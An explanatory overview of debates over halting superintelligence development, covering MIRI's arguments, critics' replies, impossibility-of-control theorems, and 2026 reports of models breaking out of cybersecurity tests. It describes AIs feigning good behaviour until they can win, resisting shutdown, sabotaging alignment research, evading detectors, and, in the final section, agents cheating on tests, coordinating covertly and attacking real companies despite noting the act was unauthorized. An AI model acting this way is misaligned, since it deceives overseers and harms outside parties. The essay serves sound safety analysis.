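MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, a very simple criterion, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food and who want sex. These desires served reproduction well enough until technology let people make junk food and contraceptives. MIRI expects a trained AI to similarly acquire goals that produce what its developers want during training, but that stop doing so once the AI is intelligent enough to find options that never arose in training.

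Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution because breeders and AI developers have aims and evolution had none. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level very far above current human abilities. MacAskill argues in his review that developers can watch an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up, and can shape it in finer detail than evolution could. He adds that they can look inside it to some extent and train against a general desire for power, which evolution rewarded.

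Yudkowsky called the post in which Christiano made this objection a solid contribution, but a critic found no answer to it in the book's online material for the relevant chapter. A MIRI staff member offered an informal answer, which neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had reviewed, using the tiger's coat as an example. A tiger's prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from that prey produced an animal that looks bright orange to humans. Selection shapes only the traits that the selector can perceive. Breeders who wanted pugs and bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe, even though they knew dogs better than anyone knows a neural network.

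The staff member had argued that very many different systems would pass any given set of tests. The critic replied that training does not choose among them at random, because neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which is probably why they can handle new inputs at all. On this view, MIRI has to show that the simplest solution that fits the data is dangerous. The staff member agreed that the tendency is real and gives some reason for hope, but did not accept that it is strong enough to solve the problem.

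Breeding seems closer to AI training than natural selection is, and this makes MIRI's near-certainty harder to justify. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely only on the evolutionary analogy in their book. They also argue that some unintended effects of training will be hard to notice, that others will be hard to fix, and that some will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time about its own aims or built further AIs. They say that if every such complication showed up early and had an easy solution, everyone would die only if a fool built the system. The dispute is then about whether developers could detect and correct a bad result.

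### MIRI's case against the usual safeguards

The best-known method of correction is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to give answers that human evaluators rate highly. MIRI points out that RLHF already encourages flattery. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that evaluators make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. Once an AI proposes plans or inventions that the evaluators cannot understand, MIRI expects the method to fail completely. In July 2023, OpenAI also wrote that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. It was announcing a team to work on the problem, which it disbanded ten months later.

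Developers have since changed their training methods. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a post replying to that blogger, doubts that any leading laboratory still uses RLHF in its old form. The commenter mentions deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, and Anthropic's training on a written constitution. These methods rely less on individual human ratings, so they avoid part of the criticism. But they still work by adjusting what a model produces, and MIRI's deeper complaint is that developers can't tell what motives lie behind that output.

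MIRI has a similar complaint about safety tests, which it compares to giving somebody power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. The obvious strategy for an AI with bad goals is to behave well until it can win, and MIRI notes that even unintelligent humans manage this. Researchers might one day have a theory that predicts real-world behaviour from behaviour in training, but MIRI thinks they are nowhere near one, and that the only full test would be to give the AI real power. Carlsmith is also very worried about this kind of deception. But he thinks that if an AI isn't deceiving anyone, its developers can learn a great deal from it about how it will behave elsewhere, and that MIRI says too little about that case.

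If an AI's behaviour is misleading, researchers could try to read its reasoning from its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. MIRI quotes specialists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said in 2024 that the field was still far from understanding neural networks. It also argues that good tools would not be enough. The same machinery makes an AI both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate dangerous part to remove. If developers train an AI until a detector stops finding dangerous thoughts, they may only have taught it to have ones the detector misses. A company that catches its AI plotting still doesn't know how to build one that won't, and a less careful rival carries on regardless.

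Some of these objections are stronger than others. Developers could partly avoid the objection about detectors by never training AI systems against some of the detectors. Carlsmith suggests keeping some adversarial tests out of training so that their results remain reliable evidence. He adds that researchers often find recognisably human concepts inside AI systems, though he warns that they tend to report the cases they can understand. The objection about careless rivals concerns the conditions in which companies work rather than their methods, and it would no longer apply if every company had to stop.

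An off switch is a safeguard only if the AI lets people use it. MIRI spent years looking for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people switch it off but would not try to get itself switched off, and Yudkowsky reported in 2022 that the effort had failed. A superintelligence could also hide its intentions until nobody was able to stop it. MIRI accepts that an AI buried deep underground with no human contact could do no harm, but it would also be useless, and companies are building AI in order to use it.

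The remaining proposal is to let AI do the alignment research, and much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about whether this could work. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion of how suddenly superintelligence might appear, quotes the optimistic version. Humans would align an AI slightly weaker than a human, use it to help align a human-level one, and use both to align the next, so they would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

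Bensinger expects "basically none" of the necessary progress to come from humans and AIs below the superhuman level if developers race ahead. For slightly superhuman AIs, he lists four likely results: the AI might be as stumped as the humans, lead them to approaches that visibly fail, persuade them of a wrong answer it is confident in, or understand that helping them is against its interests and sabotage the work. He reasons that an AI too limited to notice its own bad motives is probably too limited to solve the problem.

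This is plausible but unproven. Much useful research consists of running experiments and checking other people's work, and an AI might do a lot of it without deep insight. Carlsmith hopes for AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, and thinks they would be enough to get a great deal of alignment work done. Somebody would still have to judge whether the results were right, and MIRI doubts that enough people can. It doubts that even humans running a well-funded crash programme would recognise a good solution, because few experts can tell which proposals would be lethal and many people have reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own.

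### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Carlsmith mainly objects to MIRI's step from wrong motives to disaster. He finds it plausible that present methods will give powerful AIs strange motives, and he accepts that if a superintelligence pushed a slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme, the result would be roughly worthless to humans. But he thinks an AI can be safe without having a goal that people would want pushed to the extreme, provided it follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power.

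Such refusals could work like a moral rule. A person with a rule against lying will refuse to lie today even if this leads to five lies tomorrow, because the rule applies to each action rather than to the total number of lies. An AI could likewise refuse to disable its off switch, whatever it would gain by doing so. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being switched off.

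Carlsmith thinks that such a rule can be slightly wrong and still work. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it meets a situation where the two concepts differ and then does something catastrophic, not merely odd. Image classifiers are a real example. They don't recognise cats quite as humans do, and they are fooled by specially altered pictures that would fool no person, yet they identify cats in new photographs well. Finding the action that breaks a rule seems to him more like recognising a cat than like producing the most catlike image possible, and he thinks only the second task greatly magnifies small errors.

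He therefore thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have left a gap in their argument. They show that an AI's motives will not carry over perfectly to every situation, but they would also need to show that a slightly wrong disposition to accept correction will probably turn into a dangerous pursuit of power, even though it produced perfect behaviour in training.

MacAskill had made a similar point, calling current AIs imperfectly but not catastrophically misaligned. Bensinger replied that the problem is fragile motives, not imperfection as such. As AIs become more capable they keep finding new options, so their motives have to produce acceptable results in cases that nobody foresaw or trained for. He expects the motives to stay fragile in some way that matters, however hard developers work to make them robust. Carlsmith quotes a similar passage from the book's online supplement, which says that a superintelligence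 would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training. He thinks this is possible but avoidable. Developers could raise an AI's abilities only while it had no way to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually does, so that fewer of them would be unfamiliar.

Yudkowsky also had a more fundamental argument against corrigibility. In 2022 he compared it to teaching a system that has learned arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold for problems the system saw in training, but it contradicts everything else the system knows about numbers and would very likely fail on new kinds of problems. A rule against resisting shutdown would be a similar exception, because resisting shutdown is useful for nearly every goal.

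Carlsmith takes this problem seriously. An AI that is forbidden to lie, but is looking hard for a way to take over, may find one that involves no lies. If the AI gives the rule too little weight, it will break the rule when the stakes are high. If it gives the rule too much, it may become so afraid of breaking it that it is no longer useful. He suspects that researchers made the problem look worse than it is by assuming that a capable agent must always maximise some fixed quantity, and he is very sceptical of the theorems supposed to show this.

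Carlsmith's objection considerably weakens the grounds for MIRI's confidence, because the book's case for disaster depends heavily on the step he questions. It offers much less support for building superintelligence with today's methods. He calls strange motives in powerful AIs "extremely scary" and wants developers to use AIs of intermediate ability to find a better approach before they go further.

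### Why the wrong goals would be lethal

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the matter and energy they depend on. It would have reason to remove them because they might build a rival superintelligence with different goals. And even without intending to harm anyone, it could make Earth uninhabitable within months through waste heat alone if it built factories and power plants fast enough.

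To argue that a superintelligence could do all this, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, which would give them roughly two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to need fewer. It also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. Economists have shown that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one, but it may gain more by taking the weaker party's resources.

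MacAskill thinks the danger is real but much smaller. He described the chance of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", somewhere between 1% and 40%. One of his reasons was that an AI might be averse to risk and prefer a modest but secure arrangement with humans to a takeover attempt that could fail. Bensinger answered that taking control is not always the riskier choice, because humans left in charge might build a more ruthless rival. He also expects that a deal made while the AI was weak would stop binding it once it was confident of winning.

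Both could be right, but about different systems. An AI that might well lose has good reason to make a deal, and developers could get work out of it while that remains true. A superintelligence as powerful as MIRI describes would have no such reason unless it valued keeping promises, and whether it did would depend on what training instils.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks that most of the danger comes from the last premise. In 2022 he wrote that with unlimited retries, people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a century, as they have with other hard problems. Experiments on weak systems can provide plenty of information, but at some point developers must run a system that could kill everyone, and what they have learned has to work the first time.

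Bensinger disputes the common criticism that gradual progress removes this problem. He gives the case of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army still becomes large enough eventually, and tests done while the general could not stage a coup are little evidence of what he will do once he can. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him from wondering whether a coup would succeed, that fix would have to keep working after the balance of power had changed. The problem is worse with AI, because the system changes as well as its circumstances.

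Christiano accepts that developers have to succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn about alignment from earlier failures. He complains that Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on that try with being unable to learn beforehand. Bensinger says that MIRI considers present research relevant but insufficient, which narrows its disagreement with Christiano.

According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the book's first two parts are the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but he expects the world to change in important ways before anyone builds superintelligence. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that a difference between testing and real use does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.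 One has to say which differences matter, and he thinks the most worrying is that an AI may be working against its testers, in which case it will hide the faults they are looking for.

Yudkowsky answered with invented numbers. If two dozen things change between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, careful developers might see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, leaving six that nobody had prepared for. He doubted that even two thirds of the developers' solutions would still work after the transition, and said that two thirds would not be enough.

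The example makes his reasoning clear, but his conclusion depends on the numbers, and he has no data to support them. If most of the six surprises were harmless, or if developers could fix them in time, everyone would live. It is also hard to see what evidence from weaker systems could change his mind, which is one reason some critics call the whole argument unfalsifiable.

Yudkowsky then added that no company would be so careful anyway. Bensinger similarly writes that solutions may exist in principle, but that a competitive race for profitable products won't find them. Both claims are about the conditions under which AI is developed, and they would justify a different remedy, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He wrote that if the optimists were right about the technology and wrong only about how companies behave, the world might be able to get the extra years of careful testing through something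 less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

MacAskill questions MIRI's confidence that nothing short of a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. He says researchers would have help from AIs close to human level, and perhaps extra time gained by restricting those AIs or making deals with them. He would rather pursue many partial measures at once, including ways to slow AI progress at the most dangerous stage. In a reply to MacAskill's post, one of MIRI's defenders asked why anyone should be confident that all this work would be sufficient.

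That is a reasonable thing to ask of a company about to build a superintelligence. But it replaces the claim about present methods with the claim of insufficient knowledge. MIRI says it can predict the outcome, much as a passenger can predict what will happen to a car heading for a cliff. To defend that prediction, MIRI has to show that the partial measures would fail.

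## The claim that control is impossible in principle

MIRI thinks a safe way to build superintelligence probably exists, but that nobody is close to finding it. Some theorists go further and argue that no safe way is possible. Some of their arguments use mathematical limits on what one program can determine about another. Others rely on the limits of human understanding, or on how machines would change once they no longer needed people.

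### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the checker predicts it will finish and finishing if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist.

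Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their paper in 2021. They imagine a best case in which programmers already have a perfect definition of harm. All they need is a checker that blocks a program if it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The proof that no such checker exists is short:

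1. Take any program and any input.
2. Write a new program that runs the old one on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if and only if the old one finishes.
4. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could therefore find out whether the old program finishes, by running the checker on the new one.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so there is no perfect harm checker.

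To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that such a system could run any program a general-purpose computer can, would take the state of the world as input, and would have at least one harmful action available.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether this simple program will ever open the safe. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong, and longer tests might catch the program opening the safe but could never prove that it won't. Some other rules are even harder to check. No general method can confirm either that a program keeps a secret or that it leaks one, because an observer cannot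 distinguish a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow.

### Programs designed to be checked

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it still allows a proof that one particular program is safe, or a cautious checker that sometimes gives no answer. A developer who ran only the programs that the cautious checker approved would reject some harmless programs but never run a harmful one, provided the definition of harm was right. Pérez-Acle shows that any reliable set of rules *n* bits long leaves out some safe program that is only about *n* bits long. But a gatekeeper that doesn't have to admit every safe program may still be able to work from a checkable list that includes all the programs it must admit and no forbidden ones.

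*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build an AI whose behavior can be checked. Developers would start with components that provably behave well and combine them only in ways that preserve this. Ordinary neural networks are a promising start, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each input and so always finish. A developer could in principle test such a network on every possible input, but inputs of just 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. A more practical design adds a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. Every output of the combined system then passes the filter's check, whatever the network produces.

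This guarantee covers only single outputs, so it can fail when an agent runs in a loop and acts on its own earlier results. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A bigger problem is writing the judge, because nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, as a best case, that this problem was solved, so their theorem doesn't address what may be the hardest part of controlling an AI.

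They also doubt that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, could ever help with superintelligence. It works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, whereas a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty must handle almost anything. This practical worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without any proof of safety, and that computability theory cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense.

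One example that proponents of this claim use shows how much people can learn about particular programs. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before halting. When they wrote, about forty machines with only five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, used a computer-checked proof to settle whether each five-state machine halts, though the general halting problem remains undecidable.

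Roman Yampolskiy, the best-known defender of the impossibility claim, accepts in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. He also quotes Stuart Russell's reply that developers design the machine themselves, so they don't have to control one that arrived from outer space. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but doesn't expect developers to design a controllable machine in practice. About 10,000 people attended a top machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them went to its safety workshop. He infers that safety-minded researchers have a 1% chance of building the first general AI, or about 9% if they are ten times as productive as everyone else. If anyone else builds it first, he says, people will have to deal with what is effectively an arbitrary program.

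The estimate is very rough because it treats everyone who missed the workshop as indifferent to safety. Even if it were exact, it would describe conditions that a law could change, unlike a theorem that control is impossible. For example, a licensing law could change who builds the first general AI.

### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. Every real computer has finite memory, so a large enough second computer could in principle check its behaviour by brute force. Defenders of the impossibility claim reply that the check would take far too long.

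Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. Their proof, which resembles that of Alfonseca and colleagues, uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, it is possible to decide whether such an agent is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. Agents that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. Franco and Gershenson call the combination of model and computer "inherently dangerous", but they prove only that nobody can always verify its safety, and an agent that nobody can verify may still be harmless.

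*The Alignment Trap* (2025) extends this kind of result from perfect safety to adequate safety. Its central theorem is that verification remains coNP-complete even for someone who tolerates some errors. The coNP-complete problems are another class with no known fast general method.

All these results describe the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. A hostile superintelligence might build such programs, but developers could require it to supply a proof of safety with every program it proposes to run. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one may be very hard. A hostile AI could still waste the developers' time, but it could not get them to accept a program that did something the proof ruled out.

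Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, discusses this method and notes its drawback: the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He accepts that somebody could check one fixed system at one moment, though perhaps not quickly. But his main theorem is that when an AI rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell from a currently safe version whether the next will be safe too. A second AI would not solve the problem, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need a supervisor. He concludes that only narrow systems, whose functions no longer change, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

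As with the halting problem, the difficulty comes from allowing every possible case. Developers could permit only changes that they know preserve safety, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply to a system restricted in this way. The restriction would make the AI less able to improve itself, so he has identified a real trade-off, though nobody knows how severe it is. He also writes that no theorem can establish in advance whether a particular system will become unsafe.

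### Explanation, prediction and verification

Yampolskiy also makes a wider argument that does not depend on the halting problem. He holds that people can control an AI only if they can explain its decisions, predict them and verify that it is safe, and that they could not fully do any of these with a superintelligence. An explanation simple enough for a person to follow would leave out part of what the system did, and a complete one would be too complicated to follow. He offers a short proof that prediction is impossible. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He argues that verification can show only that a system is probably safe, because proofs contain mistakes, hardware fails and a learning system keeps changing.

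Yampolskiy's proof about prediction applies to particular decisions, and control may not require predicting those. A beginner at chess cannot predict a top program's next move but can predict that it will be legal, because the software allows only legal moves. Safety depends on whether people could make similar predictions about a superintelligence, for example that it will never disable its off switch, and the proof does not cover predictions of this kind.

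He also tries to show that every type of control fails. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would be good for them.

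Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox, in which an AI given the order "Disobey!" can neither obey nor disobey it. He argues that under delegated control the AI would be in charge and would end up changing people to suit its own values. He treats the other two types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. A commenter in *limits to the controllability of agi*, an online discussion of the argument, objects that this deals with two extremes and gives no reason why nothing in between could work, and that much of the argument depends on the meanings of words. The paradox is a good example of the second problem, because a soldier cannot carry out the order "Disobey!" either, and this does not make armies uncontrollable.

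Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, organises similar material into five limits. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict all of an AI's actions and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. The limits are:

- Incompleteness: some orders contradict themselves, as "Disobey!" does. Haider compares them to the statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, which the logician Kurt Gödel showed must exist in any sufficiently powerful system.
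- Indeterminacy: people disagree about morality, and no set of rules may be able to capture it.
- Incorrigibility: an AI pursuing a goal may resist correction.
- Unverifiability: by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound, so an AI could not fully vouch for a more powerful successor.
- Incomputability: this is the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues.

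Some of these limits matter less for preventing catastrophe than for control in general. Moral disagreement makes it hard to say what a self-driving car should do when every option injures someone, but almost everybody agrees that an AI should not exterminate humanity. The evidence for incorrigibility comes from particular designs that failed. In one, researchers tried to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone switched it off, and found that it would have no reason to use resources to keep the off switch working. This flaw is serious, but another design might avoid it. Löb's theorem restricts a system's general trust in its own reasoning, but does not stop the system from proving that a successor will never take some specific action.

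### Imperfect control and inadequate control

Even if all five limits hold and nobody can ever have complete control, the case for a ban needs the stronger conclusion that nobody can have enough control. Yampolskiy tries to establish this by arguing that when the possible harm is extinction, "there is no such thing as partial safety". In a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (2025), he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that humanity would get no second chance if one were missed.

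His point about time is a good one. If a system has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. But the risk over a century depends heavily on *p*. It is about 63% if *p* is 1%, and about 0.01% if *p* is one in a million. The annual risk could also fall as people learned more. If it began at 0.1% and halved every year, the total risk over all time would be less than 0.2%.

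The impossibility results show at most that nobody can prove *p* to be zero. They set no minimum for *p*, so they are compatible with a risk of either 63% or 0.01%. Choosing between such figures requires evidence about actual methods, as does MIRI's argument. The comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness, because engineers can build a very good engine even though a perfect one is impossible.

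Haider accepts that control will be imperfect, but instead of a ban recommends that developers stop pursuing complete control and put their resources into monitoring, human oversight and other ways of reducing the risk to a manageable level. Yampolskiy writes at the end of his own paper that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that partial safety does not exist.

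Yampolskiy also makes a more intuitive argument that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Any controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it controls, and would then need a controller of its own. He notes that babies seem to be an exception, because they get far more capable adults to look after them. He answers that the babies are safer but not in control, and that humanity would face the same choice between having a guardian and being free.

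This answer separates control from safety. The general argument for a halt rests on the risk of catastrophe, and an uncontrolled superintelligence that reliably looked after people would not be catastrophic in the sense of killing them. Many people would still refuse to live under it, and they might be right, but they would be objecting to the loss of self-government. Anyone who wants to base a ban on that objection has to defend it separately.

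Yampolskiy finally falls back on the burden of proof, arguing that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable and that those who think it is should prove it before anyone builds a superintelligence. This rule may be sensible, but it follows from the claim that we know too little and does not require a theorem that control is impossible.

### Control that slips away

Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, takes a more practical approach in *Control Inversion* (2025). He counts people as having meaningful control over an AI if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they would not keep this control over a superintelligence:

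- Control is adversarial. It puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, so they would eventually lose whatever restrictions they began with.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too quickly and in too much depth for human control to be possible or to mean much.
- Companies and countries are racing each other, delegating decisions to AI saves money, and AI systems may spread by themselves. All this works against strong controls.

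He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly growing company, so a year of the company's work feels like a week. The executive may still have every formal power, but reports are out of date before anyone can read them, and subordinates have to make nearly all the decisions. Import AI, a newsletter whose author works at Anthropic, described the essay as gesturing at some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

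The obvious reply to the first reason is that control is adversarial only if the AI's goals differ from its controllers'. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt, two AI researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out that humans have the advantage of choosing the system's goals. This helps little if developers cannot give the system the goals they chose, but whether they can depends on training methods.

The example of the slow executive is persuasive about detailed supervision but less so about all five of Aguirre's powers, because some of them do not require the executive to keep up with the company. The executive could forbid certain kinds of transaction in advance, or make the company wait for approval before doing anything irreversible. A company that waits will lose business to one that doesn't, so much of the argument depends on the third reason, which is a claim about conditions that could change.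 If every company had to wait, this competitive pressure would largely disappear.

Aguirre allows that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, but they would have to reverse almost all of their current priorities to do it. *Control Inversion* therefore does not claim that control is strictly impossible, which puts it closer to MIRI's position than to Yampolskiy's. It gives a reason to halt the present race but does not show that the halt should last forever.

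### Machines that evolve

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that general AI cannot be kept safe, even if it is a superintelligence with friendly goals. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, sets out the argument for a wider audience. *The Control Problem* (Ellen, 2023) defines general AI as machinery that learns and that can maintain itself and produce its own parts without human help. It counts as safe if somebody can guarantee that its long-term chance of causing human extinction stays below some reasonable limit. Landry and Ellen argue that nobody can guarantee this, and that such AI is certain to cause human extinction eventually.

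According to the argument, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the predicted result with the intended one, and correct any difference. Each step misses something, because sensors pick up only part of the environment, models simplify it, and small errors can grow into large ones. An AI's machinery will therefore always have some effects on the world that no controller corrects, even one built into the machinery itself.

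Parts also wear out, so the machinery must keep making new ones, and over time these will vary. Some variants will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like themselves, and those variants will become more common. This is natural selection, and it requires no intention. Ellen compares it to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces in the cats. Safety mechanisms would not stop the process, because they would remove only the harmful variants they could detect, and the others would spread.

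The last step in the argument is that machines and people need different surroundings. Manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400°C, and chips run best when very cold, while people always need something near room temperature. Selection would gradually change the planet to suit the machines, and people would die. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence". Unlike MIRI's argument about AIs that seek resources, it doesn't require the machines to seek anything.

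Evolution is usually slow, but Landry estimates that this process would take less than 500 years. The machines would begin with working code and factories, copy software almost instantly and build new hardware in days or months. Ellen gives these reasons but no calculation, and the post outlines a proof without the formal reasoning.

A commenter on the post found the ecological view valuable but did not think it was logically necessary. The commenter argued that machines could use the rest of the solar system, that different forms of life have sometimes come to live together, and that nobody had shown that a superintelligence could not keep friendly values. The commenter later cited cattle in India, which a more intelligent species could eat but mostly protects. Ellen replied that a population of machines would not make decisions as a group. Even if some left for space, others would stay,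 and those would have the advantage because they would not have used resources to leave.

That answers the point about space, but not the one about values. Selection needs inherited variation, and engineers can suppress variation in machines far better than nature can in animals. Ellen expects standardised parts and exact copying to speed the process up, but they would also let a controller compare every copy with the original. Ellen would reply that the controller does not control how components affect the world, and cannot check this just by comparing code. The outcome then depends on whether harmful variants spread faster than a very capable controller can find and remove them. Landry and Ellen need to show that the controller cannot keep up, but the argument in the post shows only that it might not.

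The argument also covers a different set of systems from the other arguments. It applies to machinery that sustains itself, however intelligent that machinery is. It would cover a network of fairly stupid factories that rebuilt themselves, but not a superintelligence in a data centre that depended on human engineers and factories. If Landry is right, the permanent ban should be on economies that can run without people.

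### What impossibility would justify

A proof that superintelligence cannot be controlled would justify a permanent prohibition, because no condition for lifting the ban could be met. Further research on control could not make superintelligence safe, and neither could stronger institutions, since a careful government would fail to control it just as a careless company would. A pause would be useful only for organising the prohibition.

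A proof that control is impossible would justify prohibiting only the systems it covers. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make narrow systems safe, and suggests combining many of them to do some of the work of a general intelligence. In his 2022 paper, he proposes considering limited moratoriums and bans on some types of AI rather than a complete ban. Ellen goes further and writes that if nobody can contain such machinery, that is reason enough never to come close to building it.

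A permanent ban would also have to work every year, in every country, for as long as anyone could build the machine. Yampolskiy's own maxim is that "every security system will eventually fail", and a ban is a security system too. Its supporters would therefore have to show that a ban would probably last longer than control, not just that control must eventually fail.

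## What failures of present systems show

In the summer of 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Advocates of a halt took this as an early sign of what stronger systems will do, while critics saw mistakes that the companies had found and could fix. Both readings depend on distinguishing the fault that let a model reach the outside world from what the model then did.

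All the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to attack a practice target. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, because the filters would hide what it can do.

### The incidents

In July, OpenAI models left a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers. Agents running an internal research model carried out most of the attack. They were meant to work separately, but they left messages for one another, divided up the work and followed each other's instructions. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized",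 then kept working towards a solution. Some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI partly blamed training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced this. The test made things worse, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also blamed its safeguards, because it had not applied the protections that come with its public models or the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

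OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It isolated its test environments more strictly, required monitoring whenever its more powerful models use tools in training or tests, and began to reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It also gave access to outsiders, and Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating and published 91 pages.

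OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments built by Irregular, a testing company. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

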